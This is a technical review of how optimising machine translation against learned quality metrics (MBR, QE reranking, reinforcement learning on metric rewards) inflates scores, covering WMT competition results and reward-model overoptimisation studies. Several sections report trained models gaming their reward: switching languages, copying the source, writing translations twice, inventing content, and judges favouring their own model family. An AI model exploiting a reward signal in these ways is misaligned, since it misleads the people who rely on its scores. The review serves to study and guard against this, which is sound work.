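Single-metric selection can introduce errors in meaning. In one of Kovacs and colleagues' examples, which involves Chinese, the source says that something has "not yet" shipped, but the chosen translation says that it is out of stock.

The sentence reads well and is still about a purchase that hasn't arrived, but the stated fact has changed. A product that hasn't shipped may still be in the warehouse, so a customer might wait for it, but they might cancel the order if the product is out of stock.

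Under MQM, a mistake like this would normally count as a major error and add 5 penalty points. If another candidate says "not yet shipped" but has two minor style flaws, which add 2 points, human raters would score that clumsier translation better. Metric-guided decoding will choose the wrong one if the metric penalises the two flaws more than the changed fact, much as COMET penalised a misspelt noun more than a wrong number in Amrhein and Sennrich's tests.

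If the metric scores "out of stock" as a close paraphrase of "not yet shipped", adding pseudo-references won't help, and the choice of translation can then depend on smoother wording.

### Choosing with several metrics

A different metric might penalise the changed fact properly, so an ensemble of metrics can reduce the error as long as they don't all share it.

The raw scores are hard to average because the metrics use different scales. On MetricX, for example, good translations score close to 0 and bad ones score higher, while on COMET better translations score higher. A metric with widely spread scores would also influence the average more than one with tightly packed scores.

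Kovacs and colleagues avoided this with rank averaging. They ranked all 128 candidates by each metric's MBR or QE score, with 1 for the best, and chose the candidate with the lowest average rank. In an invented example, one candidate ranks 1st, 40th and 52nd on three metrics, for an average of 31, and another ranks 6th, 9th and 12th, for an average of 9. The second candidate wins even though it isn't first on any metric.

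Ranks discard the distances between scores. If nine metrics miss a serious error and a tenth detects it, the tenth can only rank the candidate last. In a pool of 128, that worsens the candidate's average rank by at most 12.7 places, however bad the tenth metric's score was.

The ensemble rankAvg:noNC, which leaves out metrics licensed only for non-commercial use, beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation (p < 0.001). Kovacs and colleagues tested many methods, so some comparisons would reach p = 0.05 by chance. A result below 0.001 would remain significant even after a standard correction for 50 comparisons.

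The pool of 128 candidates therefore contained translations better than the greedy one, and combining the metrics made it possible to find them. This agrees with the 2022 results, in which tuned reranking with four QE metrics did better than COMET-QE alone in all four settings. But metrics used in an ensemble can no longer serve as held-out checks, so anyone who decodes this way depends even more on human raters.

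### Why the gain disappeared

Kovacs and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier studies to the greater fluency of newer models. Older systems often wrote clumsy sentences, and learned metrics are good at picking out fluent ones, so the gain in fluency could outweigh some loss of accuracy. Gemini's greedy translations are already fluent, so selection improves them less but still introduces errors like the "out of stock" one.

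The error counts from *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* fit only part of this explanation. In English–German, MBR with the newer BLEURT reduced major errors of awkward style from 66 with beam search to 46. But it also reduced mistranslations from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7, and terms inappropriate for the context from 151 to 98. Accuracy improved on balance, so there was no net loss for better fluency to mask. More plausibly, MBR corrected some accuracy errors and introduced others, and a stronger model leaves fewer to correct.

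Other evidence suggests that a fluent model can still become more fluent, at least in literary translation. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) tested a different method, in which a language model repeatedly revises its own translation. Professional translators compared first-draft translations of literary texts by DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model than Gemini 1.0 Pro, with versions revised four times. They strongly preferred the revised versions for fluency, style and terminology, but their preferences on accuracy were mixed.

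Treating the metric's score as quality plus error suggests another explanation, which doesn't require distinguishing fluency from accuracy. A stronger translation model may produce candidates that are closer together in quality, while the metric's errors stay about the same size. In an invented example, the greedy translation is one standard deviation of quality better than the average sample, and the metric's error has a standard deviation of 1.

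If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 128 candidates is on average 1.83 points better than a typical sample, compared with 1.00 for the greedy translation. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.3, these advantages fall to 0.22 and 0.30, so greedy decoding is better, even though the selected candidate's metric score would still average 2.70 points above a typical sample's. An ensemble reduces the error and can put selection ahead again. With an error of 0.5 instead of 1, the selected candidate's advantage in quality rises to 0.40.

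These explanations are compatible, and the published results can't separate them because the baselines also changed from beam search to greedy decoding, and the candidate pools, metrics and languages differed between the studies. A direct test would use the same metrics to choose translations from an old model and a new one, then have the same raters mark accuracy and fluency errors in both sets.

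### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Gemini 1.0 Pro dates from December 2023, and nobody appears to have published an equally large human comparison of single-metric selection and greedy decoding with a current model. The closest is the English–Japanese evaluation by Tan and colleagues, which found an improvement at all five sizes of Qwen2.5. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates with COMETKiwi raised the average rating by 16.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 22.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller for the larger models, at 9.6 points for 14 billion parameters, 5.9 for 32 billion and 5.2 for 72 billion.

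Both explanations would predict this shrinking gain. However, the baseline was one random sample at τ = 1, which is usually worse than a greedy translation. In the Korean–Italian comparison described earlier, greedy decoding scored slightly higher on COMET than MBR did at τ = 1, while the average random sample scored well below both. Some or all of the 5.2-point gain at 72 billion parameters might therefore disappear if greedy decoding were the baseline. The averages are also noisy because there were only 50 segments per model. For example, the single samples from the 7-billion-parameter model got a slightly lower average rating than those from the 3-billion-parameter model.

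When the translation model is weak in the target language, metric-guided decoding can select translations that switch into other languages, as often happened for English–Icelandic. As Tan and colleagues increased the number of candidates, every neural metric rose steadily, while chrF++ fell for all the models except the largest. In one example about prison oversight, the single sample was garbled Icelandic with a COMETKiwi score of 0.30. The best-scoring of 1,024 candidates scored 0.80, although it was almost entirely in Chinese. Annotators didn't rate the Icelandic output.

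*Ladders in Chaos* (2026) used human ratings to compare translations that a language model had revised over several turns with translations that a selector chose from independent samples. Annotators found that one round of revision improved accuracy, fluency and style over direct translation. The study also found lower accuracy in the sequential approach, perhaps because the source sentence loses influence as the conversation grows. Results varied a lot by language, with poor ratings for English–Dutch and good ones for English–Chinese. Because revision changes the candidates, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing by a metric.

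*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a reranking method that compares candidate translations with each other in a round-robin vote. Its choices correlated much better with human judgments than those of standard metric-guided decoding. This supports comparing candidates directly over scoring each one separately, but it doesn't by itself establish that the selected translations are better than a greedy one.

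Many studies still rely on automatic scores. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, measured how many candidates different sentences need, using up to 1,024 from recent language models. With Tower-Plus 2B, about 40% of sentences needed more than 128 candidates to reach 95% of their total improvement. For MBR, they used COMET both to choose translations and to measure the improvement, and they acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to other metrics. The late gains could therefore be a mix of better translations and inflated scores.

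*Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), which studies stopping candidate generation early, selects candidates with COMET or COMETKiwi. It partly guards against over-fitting to these metrics by also using a language model, Gemma 4 31B, as a judge. Because Gemma works differently from both metrics, it is less likely to share COMET's errors than another metric in the COMET family, but only human ratings can establish whether it does.

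## Detecting inflated scores in competitions and evaluations

The WMT competition produces a large public record of automatic scores alongside human judgments. Dozens of systems enter each year, and professional annotators rate the translations. But the competition isn't a controlled experiment, because teams choose their own models, training data and decoding methods. An entry that uses MBR therefore differs from its rivals in many other ways.

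### Tower at WMT24

WMT24 had 28 participants and 11 language pairs, and the organisers added translations from eight large language models and four online services. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) compares an automatic ranking of these systems with a human one. The automatic ranking put Unbabel-Tower70B first in every language pair. This system was a version of the translation company Unbabel's Tower-v2 that chose its output by MBR decoding with COMET.

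For the human ranking, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they highlight the errors in a translation and then give it a score from 0 to 100. Tower won eight of the 11 language pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the automatic ranking had never put first, won nine. (The wins add up to more than 11 because systems that are too close to separate share a win.)

Eight wins were still the most for any participant's system, so Tower was strong even though its scores were inflated. The automatic ranking correctly identified Tower as a good system but misplaced it relative to the very best, a comparison people often want from a ranking. The competition can't show how MBR affected the translations themselves, because the organisers had no version of Tower without it. MBR may have improved them by less than the scores suggested, or made some of them worse.

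Kocmi and colleagues think the likely cause is that Tower's decoding and the automatic ranking both used COMET. According to *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, however, the ranking combined MetricX-XL with CometKiwi-XL. CometKiwi is closely related to COMET, but MetricX comes from a different developer. If that is correct, Tower came first in all 11 language pairs even though the ranking did not use the exact metric Tower had optimised.

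### What the organisers changed

For WMT25, the organisers planned to use a panel of large language models as judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that its automatic results might favour entries using QE reranking or MBR, and said that the human ranking would replace them. But human evaluation covered only half of the 30 language pairs.

Even when a system has both a metric ranking and a human ranking, a difference between them is hard to interpret. *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek et al., 2025) describes an entry that used metric-guided decoding. The team also fine-tuned its model with Contrastive Preference Optimization, which trains a model towards translations that metrics score highly, retrieved human translations to help it, and corrected the output with a rule-based program. Metrics could therefore have inflated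 the entry's scores in both training and decoding. If a system like this ranks lower with humans than with metrics, we can't tell from the rankings alone which stage was responsible.

The organisers went further in 2026, when Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that humans would evaluate every system, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". This matters because organisers who use a metric to choose which systems annotators see may include a system because its score is inflated and exclude one that translates well but scores badly. WMT (2026) kept an exception for obviously broken systems and planned not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

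Without that ranking, no 2026 entry has a pair of results like Tower's. The nearest equivalent is how well each metric reproduced the human ranking, which WMT measures with soft pairwise accuracy. For every two systems, a statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value for one being better than the other, and the same test on the metric's scores gives another. The metric's accuracy on that pair is one minus the difference between the two p-values. If the humans' p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, the accuracy is 0.72. If the metric is just as confident in the opposite direction, at 0.98, it is 0.04. *Hy-MT3* gives the averages over eight language directions at WMT26:

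| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.862 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 0.724 |

COMETKiwi, a common choice for QE reranking, did worst of these. Optimisation could partly explain this, because systems tuned towards COMETKiwi would rise in its ranking but not in the human one. COMETKiwi may also be an old metric that works poorly on recent systems and longer texts. The machine-derived references that WMT used that year probably helped chrF somewhat, because they are likely to share more wording with the entries than a translation written from scratch would.

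These figures favour a language model as the judge for an automatic ranking, but some entrants now use language models to choose their output. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a system that generated candidates with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose among them. If the organisers had ranked the entries with Gemini 3.6 Flash, this entry might have had the same kind of advantage as Tower in 2024.

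### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to Mint*, whose lead author José Pombal works at Unbabel, treats Tower's result as a case of *metric interference*, which occurs when a metric influences a system's output and that output is then scored with the same metric or a related one. The interference is direct if the metric is used to choose among finished translations, as in MBR, and indirect if it influences the model through training data or tuning.

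Pombal and colleagues tested the indirect kind by fine-tuning a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples at random or took those that one of three QE metrics scored highest. These are the results for English–Chinese (a lower MetricX score is better):

| Training data chosen by | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
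| Random choice | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| COMETKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

On each QE metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric. All three models probably did improve on the one trained on randomly selected data, since BLEU also rose for each of them. But which filter looks best depends on which QE metric is used to compare them.

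Direct interference had a larger effect. In the English–Chinese experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 described earlier, MBR with COMET raised COMET but lowered chrF, and BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. MBR with chrF had little effect, raising chrF by 0.2 and lowering COMET by 0.1. The pattern was similar with 50 candidates and the 70-billion-parameter model.

The averages don't show whether every sentence changed a little or some changed a lot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared the scores sentence by sentence. To measure how often COMET and chrF disagree without any optimisation, they first compared greedy translations from the large and small versions of Tower. The metrics agreed on which version was better for more than 70% of sentences. The researchers then compared the small model's MBR output with its greedy output. Agreement fell to about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF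 fell for about a third of the sentences, so a minority of sentences accounts for the conflict between the averages.

Some of that third must be good paraphrases, which lower chrF without being worse translations. Pombal and colleagues therefore also checked COMET against a better measure than chrF, the English–Chinese human scores from WMT24. They compared GPT-4 and Tower, which used COMET-based MBR, with four other systems that they were sure had not used COMET. For Tower, COMET's relationship with the human scores was distorted in the same way as its relationship with chrF, which is hard to explain by paraphrasing alone.

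### Why a related metric is inflated too

A common precaution is to choose translations with one metric and grade them with another. Pombal and colleagues object that this works only if the two metrics have nothing in common except their agreement with humans. Learned metrics rarely meet that condition because their designs and training data are similar.

The quality-plus-error model from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose the second metric's errors are normally distributed, are as large as the first metric's, and have a correlation of k with them. If selection by the first metric produces a winner with an average error of E, the second metric will overrate that winner by k × E on average. In the earlier example with 1,024 candidates, the cool pool's winner had a quality of 2.91 and an error of 0.73, and the hot pool's had a quality of 1.44 and an error of 3.80. The second metric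 would score them as follows:

| Correlation of errors (k) | Cool winner | Hot winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 | 3.12 | 2.58 |
| 0.6 | 3.34 | 3.72 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second metric still ranks the two winners correctly but makes the gap look much smaller than it is. Above about 0.48, it ranks them in the wrong order, and a researcher who followed the usual advice would conclude that two metrics supported the higher temperature. This may have happened for English–Chinese in the 2023 experiment, where COMET20 rose along with BLEURT.

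The relevant correlation is between the metrics' errors, which automatic scores alone don't show. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the sentence scores of COMET and BLEURT, but part of that arises because both metrics track real quality. Separating that part from the correlation between their errors requires human scores for the same translations.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2 for MBR, the score from a second judge, InstructScore, also rose slightly. When they used InstructScore for MBR, the Prometheus 2 score rose slightly too. COMET and chrF scores fell in both cases. A researcher who used one judge to choose translations and the other to check them would have reported an improvement. Nobody collected human ratings of these translations, so the judges' scores could conceivably be right, but their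 agreement adds little evidence if the judges share the same biases.

A judge model may also favor translations from its own model family. *Hy-MT3* scores translation models with two evaluation methods. The first averages the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, and the second uses an OpenAI model. Among systems that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first by almost two points out of 100 under the first method but fourth under the second, a pattern that favoritism would produce. Without the reasoning step, however, it ranked fifth under the first method and sixth under the second, so there was little sign of an advantage.

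*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that FACET, a judge that works without reference translations, ranked human-edited machine translations near the top and translations that humans had written from scratch much lower. The edited versions may have been more polished. Or the judge may penalise translations that depart from the structure of the source sentence, in which case choosing by its scores would push a system towards literal translation. FACET's developers had no human ratings that could distinguish between these explanations.

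### Correcting the score

If interference distorts the usual relationship between COMET and other metrics, it may be possible to estimate the COMET score a translation would have received without it. Pombal and colleagues' method for this, MintAdjust, uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees. They train it on translations that no metric has influenced, to predict each one's COMET score from its scores on chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. They then apply it to the translations chosen with COMET and use the predicted score in place of the real one. The method requires no human ratings.

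Suppose COMET normally rises by half a point when COMETKiwi rises by one, and MBR with COMET raises COMET by 1.2 points and COMETKiwi by 0.8. The usual relationship predicts a COMET gain of only 0.4, so MintAdjust removes the other 0.8 as inflation. But if half of the COMETKiwi gain was inflated, half of the remaining 0.4 is too. MintAdjust's developers recognise that it can remove only inflation that the other metrics don't share, and they hope that using several metrics will partly dilute each one's bias.

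The method was tested on Tower's WMT24 entry, with the program trained on Tower's greedy translations. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for pairs of systems that include Tower. The strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | Tower against all systems | Tower against strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
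| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET, corrected by MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all systems, the correction made practically no difference. Against strong rivals it gained 0.0071, but that column covers only 32 comparisons (three in each of 11 language pairs, with Gemini missing for Icelandic). The gain equals about a quarter of one comparison going from completely wrong to completely right.

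More surprisingly, uncorrected COMET, the metric Tower had optimised, matched the human ranking better than COMETKiwi or MetricX did, so switching to either of them would not have made the ranking more accurate.

Pombal and colleagues also tried other versions of MintAdjust. The best, trained on every other system available and using only metrics that need a reference, reached an accuracy of 0.8656 over all systems. But it was the best of 18 combinations of training systems and metrics, all tested on the same data, so selection probably inflated its score somewhat too. A version using only QE metrics reached 0.8199, slightly below uncorrected COMET.

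### What each warning sign can miss

Blind ratings, in which annotators don't know which system produced a translation, are the strongest check because they don't depend on any metric's errors. But individual ratings are noisy. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a given translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If two systems differ by two points and different annotators rate each of them, the evaluation needs almost 600 segments per system for the difference to be twice its standard error. A small human evaluation can therefore easily miss real over-fitting. Having the same annotator rate both versions, as Kovacs and colleagues did, reduces the noise.

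The automatic judge in the same test varied by only 3.3 points across ten runs, but this consistency doesn't make it a better check for over-fitting. A judge can score consistently while missing the same error every time, and selection can exploit errors that are consistently missed.

Human rankings also depend on the instructions. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of rating translations from WMT24 and found that the rankings were inconsistent. It also found that qualified annotators with enough time made finer distinctions between systems. Hurried annotators could easily overlook a fluent mistranslation like the "out of stock" one, because noticing it requires a careful comparison with the source.

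The next best sign is a fall in an unrelated metric, usually chrF or BLEU. These share no training data with COMET, and a fall is easy to check. But they may penalise good paraphrases, as BLEU did in the 2023 evaluation, and this can make them very misleading. At WMT24, chrF's soft pairwise accuracy was only 0.4556 on comparisons between Tower and its strong rivals, while a metric that gave every comparison a p-value of 0.5, favouring neither system, would score at least 0.5. The fall in chrF was a reasonable warning that Tower's COMET score was inflated, but chrF was a much worse guide than COMET to how good Tower was.

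chrF can also miss serious errors. Changing 1970 to 1980 alters a single character, so a slightly closer match elsewhere in the sentence can easily make up for it.

Both kinds of metric also depend on the quality of the reference. At WMT24, the organisers used a language model to check the human references, and it gave the Hindi ones a poor score. The agency that supplied them said they were flawless, but annotators later ranked them below the best systems. *REBEAL* (2026) deliberately damaged references to test the effect on the ranking of nine systems for translation into German, Chinese and Korean. With five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. When the references contained the wrong names, chrF reversed eight pairs, while xCOMET and MetricX reversed two or three. References in the wrong language disturbed the learned metrics but barely affected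 chrF. A disagreement between COMET and chrF can therefore come from the reference, even when nobody has optimised a system for either metric.

Comparing the metrics sentence by sentence can reveal over-fitting that doesn't show in the averages, for example when large gains on easy sentences offset losses on hard ones. The comparison needs a baseline for how often the metrics normally disagree, such as Pombal and colleagues' comparison of two greedy systems. If the metrics moved in opposite directions on a third of sentences, that would be little evidence of over-fitting if they normally did so on a third.

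It also can't identify which sentences got worse. *In the Blind* (2026) found that three learned metrics agreed with human preferences between individual translations only 56–58% of the time on WMT25 data. The University of Amsterdam team behind the UvA-MT entry compared eight English–Chinese translations of each text and found that a learned metric's top choice was also the humans' favorite for 14–18% of texts, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The share of conflicting sentences in a whole test set can still be informative, but researchers would have to read the sentences, or pay someone to rate them, to find the actual errors.

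A fall in the translation model's log-probability is the weakest sign of inflated scores. It is easy to compute when the model's probabilities are available, which they often aren't for commercial systems, and it can show that a new setting has moved the output far from what the model would normally write. In the 2023 English–German evaluation, it correctly indicated a problem with the higher temperature, but it would have more strongly, and wrongly, indicated one with the human translation. Some errors raise log-probability. Leaving out a clause, for example, can make a translation more probable simply because it is shorter.

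## Experiments that increase optimisation against a learned score

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing two or three finished outputs, such as a greedy translation and the winner from one pool. Other experiments increase the optimisation in steps and measure quality at each step, which can show where quality stops rising with the score. In the best-known of these, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised a GPT-3 model's responses to written instructions, and quality first rose and then fell.

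### The rise and fall of the gold score

Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

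For best-of-N, the gold scores fit a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The score is the gain over an average unselected response, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues used N to calculate the divergence, with a formula that Beirami and colleagues later proved gives an upper limit. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

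The gain declines gradually after its peak because d grows so slowly with N. If the peak is at d = 2, or about 148 candidates, then 4 candidates would give 64% of the maximum gain, 1,024 would give 95%, and 60,000 would give 66%. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions remained accurate when they tested it with up to 60,000.

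For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d), with different constants. This curve falls more slowly after its peak, and the gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger divergence to reach its peak, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores.

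If errors in the learned score were independent and normally distributed, they would inflate it without making quality fall. Gao and colleagues point out that a falling gold score therefore means that the errors violate those assumptions or that something else is causing the fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest, for example, that the errors might be larger for unusual responses.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was barely better than chance. But a larger language model did not reduce over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If translation models behave similarly, this would fit the smaller improvements that Tan and colleagues' annotators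 found for larger models.

Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence from the original model, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What a gold model cannot show

The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how well the gold model matches human judgement. If the gold model overrates long responses, the proxies will learn to do the same, and extra length will raise the gold score even if it doesn't improve quality. Human ratings could therefore start to fall while the gold score is still rising. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, unlike human raters. The shape of the curve is good evidence that quality can fall under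 continued optimisation, but the position of the peak is weak evidence of when professional translators would notice a decline.

The same limit applies to a recent follow-up by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

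√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, the limit comes from the data, and further optimisation mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data are also an expensive way to raise that limit. Ignoring constants, doubling it means multiplying log M by four, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted the results closely, including when Aouad and colleagues added noise to the gold model's choices. Translation metrics mostly learn from ratings instead of comparisons, so these numbers don't transfer directly, but it would be surprising if a metric could support unlimited selection on a fixed set of ratings.

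### Training a translation model on its own best outputs

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used QE metrics to train translation models. In each round, the model generated eight candidates for each of 1,024 source sentences at τ = 0.85. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the candidate the metric scored highest for each sentence. They ran 10 rounds with LLaMA-2-7B and 20 with NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model.

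With COMET-QE-DA, an early QE metric from the COMET family, as the reward, BLEURT fell while the reward rose in three of the four combinations of model and data. In two of these, BLEURT rose before it fell, much like Gao and colleagues' gold score, and in the third it fell from the start.

In one Chinese–English example, the metric gave 2.84 to the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", but 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone", and 4.58 to a translation into German. Both kinds of error were rare early in training but could become common very quickly in later rounds.

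He and colleagues responded by detecting them directly. They compared each translation's length with the source's and used a language identifier to check the output language. Any candidate that failed either check could no longer be selected. The table shows the average results for NLLB on four translation directions between English, Ukrainian and Czech, where over-optimisation was worst.

| Model | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
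|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the metric | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| Trained on COMET-QE-DA | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| The same, with both checks | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

Without the checks, COMET rose by 2.4 points even though much of the output was in the wrong language, so anyone using it as the held-out metric would have reported a modest success. He and colleagues suspect that COMET and COMET-QE share this weakness because they are so similar.

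The checks catch only the kinds of error they were designed to detect. When He and colleagues used another QE metric, UniTE-MUP, to train NLLB on English, German and Chinese, the BLEURT score ended slightly lower than it started, even with the checks (60.5 against 61.2). They attribute this to other kinds of error. For instance, hallucinations of normal length in the right language would pass both checks.

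Professional translators compared the LLaMA model before training with the version trained with both checks. They judged the trained model's output as good or better for 92.5% of English–Chinese sentences and 87.3% of Chinese–English ones. They did not rate the model trained without checks, so the evidence for the decline comes from automatic metrics and from reading the output. This evidence is fairly convincing here, because a translation into the wrong language is a failure however a human would rate it.

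### Why training can go further than selection

Selection during decoding can only return an output the sampler has produced, and choosing among N candidates makes any output at most N times as likely. Training changes the sampler itself, so each round starts from a model that is already more likely to produce the outputs that scored best in the previous round.

In an idealised version of He and colleagues' procedure, each round of fine-tuning would make the model produce outputs exactly as often as they had won the best-of-eight selection. The second round's winner would then be equivalent to the best of 64 original samples, and the tenth round's winner to the best of 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

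If one sample in 10,000 is in the wrong language and the metric always prefers it, selecting from 1,024 candidates would yield such an output about 10% of the time. Under repeated training, the share of such outputs would rise to 0.08% after one round, 0.6% after two, 5% after three, 34% after four and 96% after five. This resembles the late surge that He and colleagues observed, although in real training, fine-tuning reproduces the selected outputs imperfectly and each round uses different source sentences.

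Training can also spread an error from one sentence to others. Decoding has to find a high-scoring mistake separately for each source sentence, but a model can learn to produce one kind of output that scores well across source sentences, as Yan and colleagues' model did with its hotel review.

Yet training doesn't always apply more pressure in practice. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, compared it with reranking and MBR, using the same metrics and the same starting model. For the two decoding methods they generated 100 candidates per sentence. These are their English–French results on the WMT 2015 data:

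| Method | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.5 | 80.5 | 68.1 | 35.62 |
| Training on COMET-QE | 17.7 | 82.4 | 68.1 | 36.25 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 39.1 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 29.99 |
| Training on COMET | 17.4 | 82.2 | 67.6 | 36.62 |
| MBR with COMET | 27.0 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 34.89 |

Reranking nearly tripled the COMET-QE score but lowered BLEU by more than 5 points and BLEURT by almost 2. Training on COMET-QE raised BLEU slightly and left BLEURT unchanged. Ramos and colleagues conclude that training generalises better and that the reranked translations may be over-fitted.

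But training may have looked safer mainly because it optimised the metric much less. It raised COMET-QE by only 4.2 points, against 25.6 for reranking, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest comparing methods at similar proxy scores. Ramos and colleagues also trained on beam search output, which varies little, so the model had few unusual translations to learn from. They had no human ratings, and the 2023 temperature experiment showed that BLEU can fall when translations improve.

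### Wrong languages, copied sentences and padding

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found many of the same failures with a much newer metric. To improve translation for languages with few existing translations, they trained on source text alone and used MetricX without references as the reward. They reversed the sign of its scores, so 0 is the best and −25 the worst.

One English source sentence says that the head of Ring started the doorbell company because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. The model was supposed to translate this into Chinese. The metric gave −3.70 to a Chinese version that invented details about using doorbells to attract customers, and −3.59 to a Japanese translation. It gave an English paraphrase −0.66, which is close to perfect. Liu and colleagues also report that it gave a perfect score to an exact copy of the source.

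A model with half a billion parameters learned to write every translation twice. Liu and colleagues think MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. The larger models they trained did not repeat their translations.

Their method, WALAR, adds two components to the reward. The first is word alignment. A separate language model turns each word of the source and the translation into a vector that reflects its context, and the program pairs words with similar vectors. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a partner in the source, which falls when the model adds content. Recall is the share of the source's words that have a partner in the translation, which falls when the model leaves something out. The program combines the two into an F1 score between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 20 and adds it to the MetricX score.

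Word alignment alone would encourage copying, because a copied word matches the original very well. The second component is therefore a language identifier, which scores the output −25 if it is in the wrong language. Another program first masks any fragments in a different language, so that copied words inside an otherwise correct translation don't earn alignment points.

The next table shows how each component affected LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model. The scores are for translation from seven languages into about a hundred. spBLEU is a version of BLEU designed for many languages. Liu and colleagues gave wrong-language output the minimum xCOMET score. The human references averaged 62 tokens.

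| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 4.0% | 79 |
| Full WALAR reward | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.4% | 65 |

With MetricX alone, the model almost stopped translating into the requested language. The language check fixed that, and xCOMET rose 5 points above its starting value, but spBLEU was still 3 points below where it started. Adding word alignment brought the translations close to the references in length and raised spBLEU by almost 6 points.

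xCOMET was slightly higher without word alignment in the reward, although Liu and colleagues describe the full reward as the best on both metrics. A team that relied on xCOMET would therefore have kept the reward that produced padded translations.

The weight on word alignment can also be too high. On separate development data, raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX got worse and xCOMET fell by about a point. At 25, spBLEU dropped to 16.66, and MetricX and xCOMET were at their worst. Word alignment is also a learned score with errors. A good idiomatic translation may have few words that match the source one to one, so a strong alignment reward could push a model towards literal translation.

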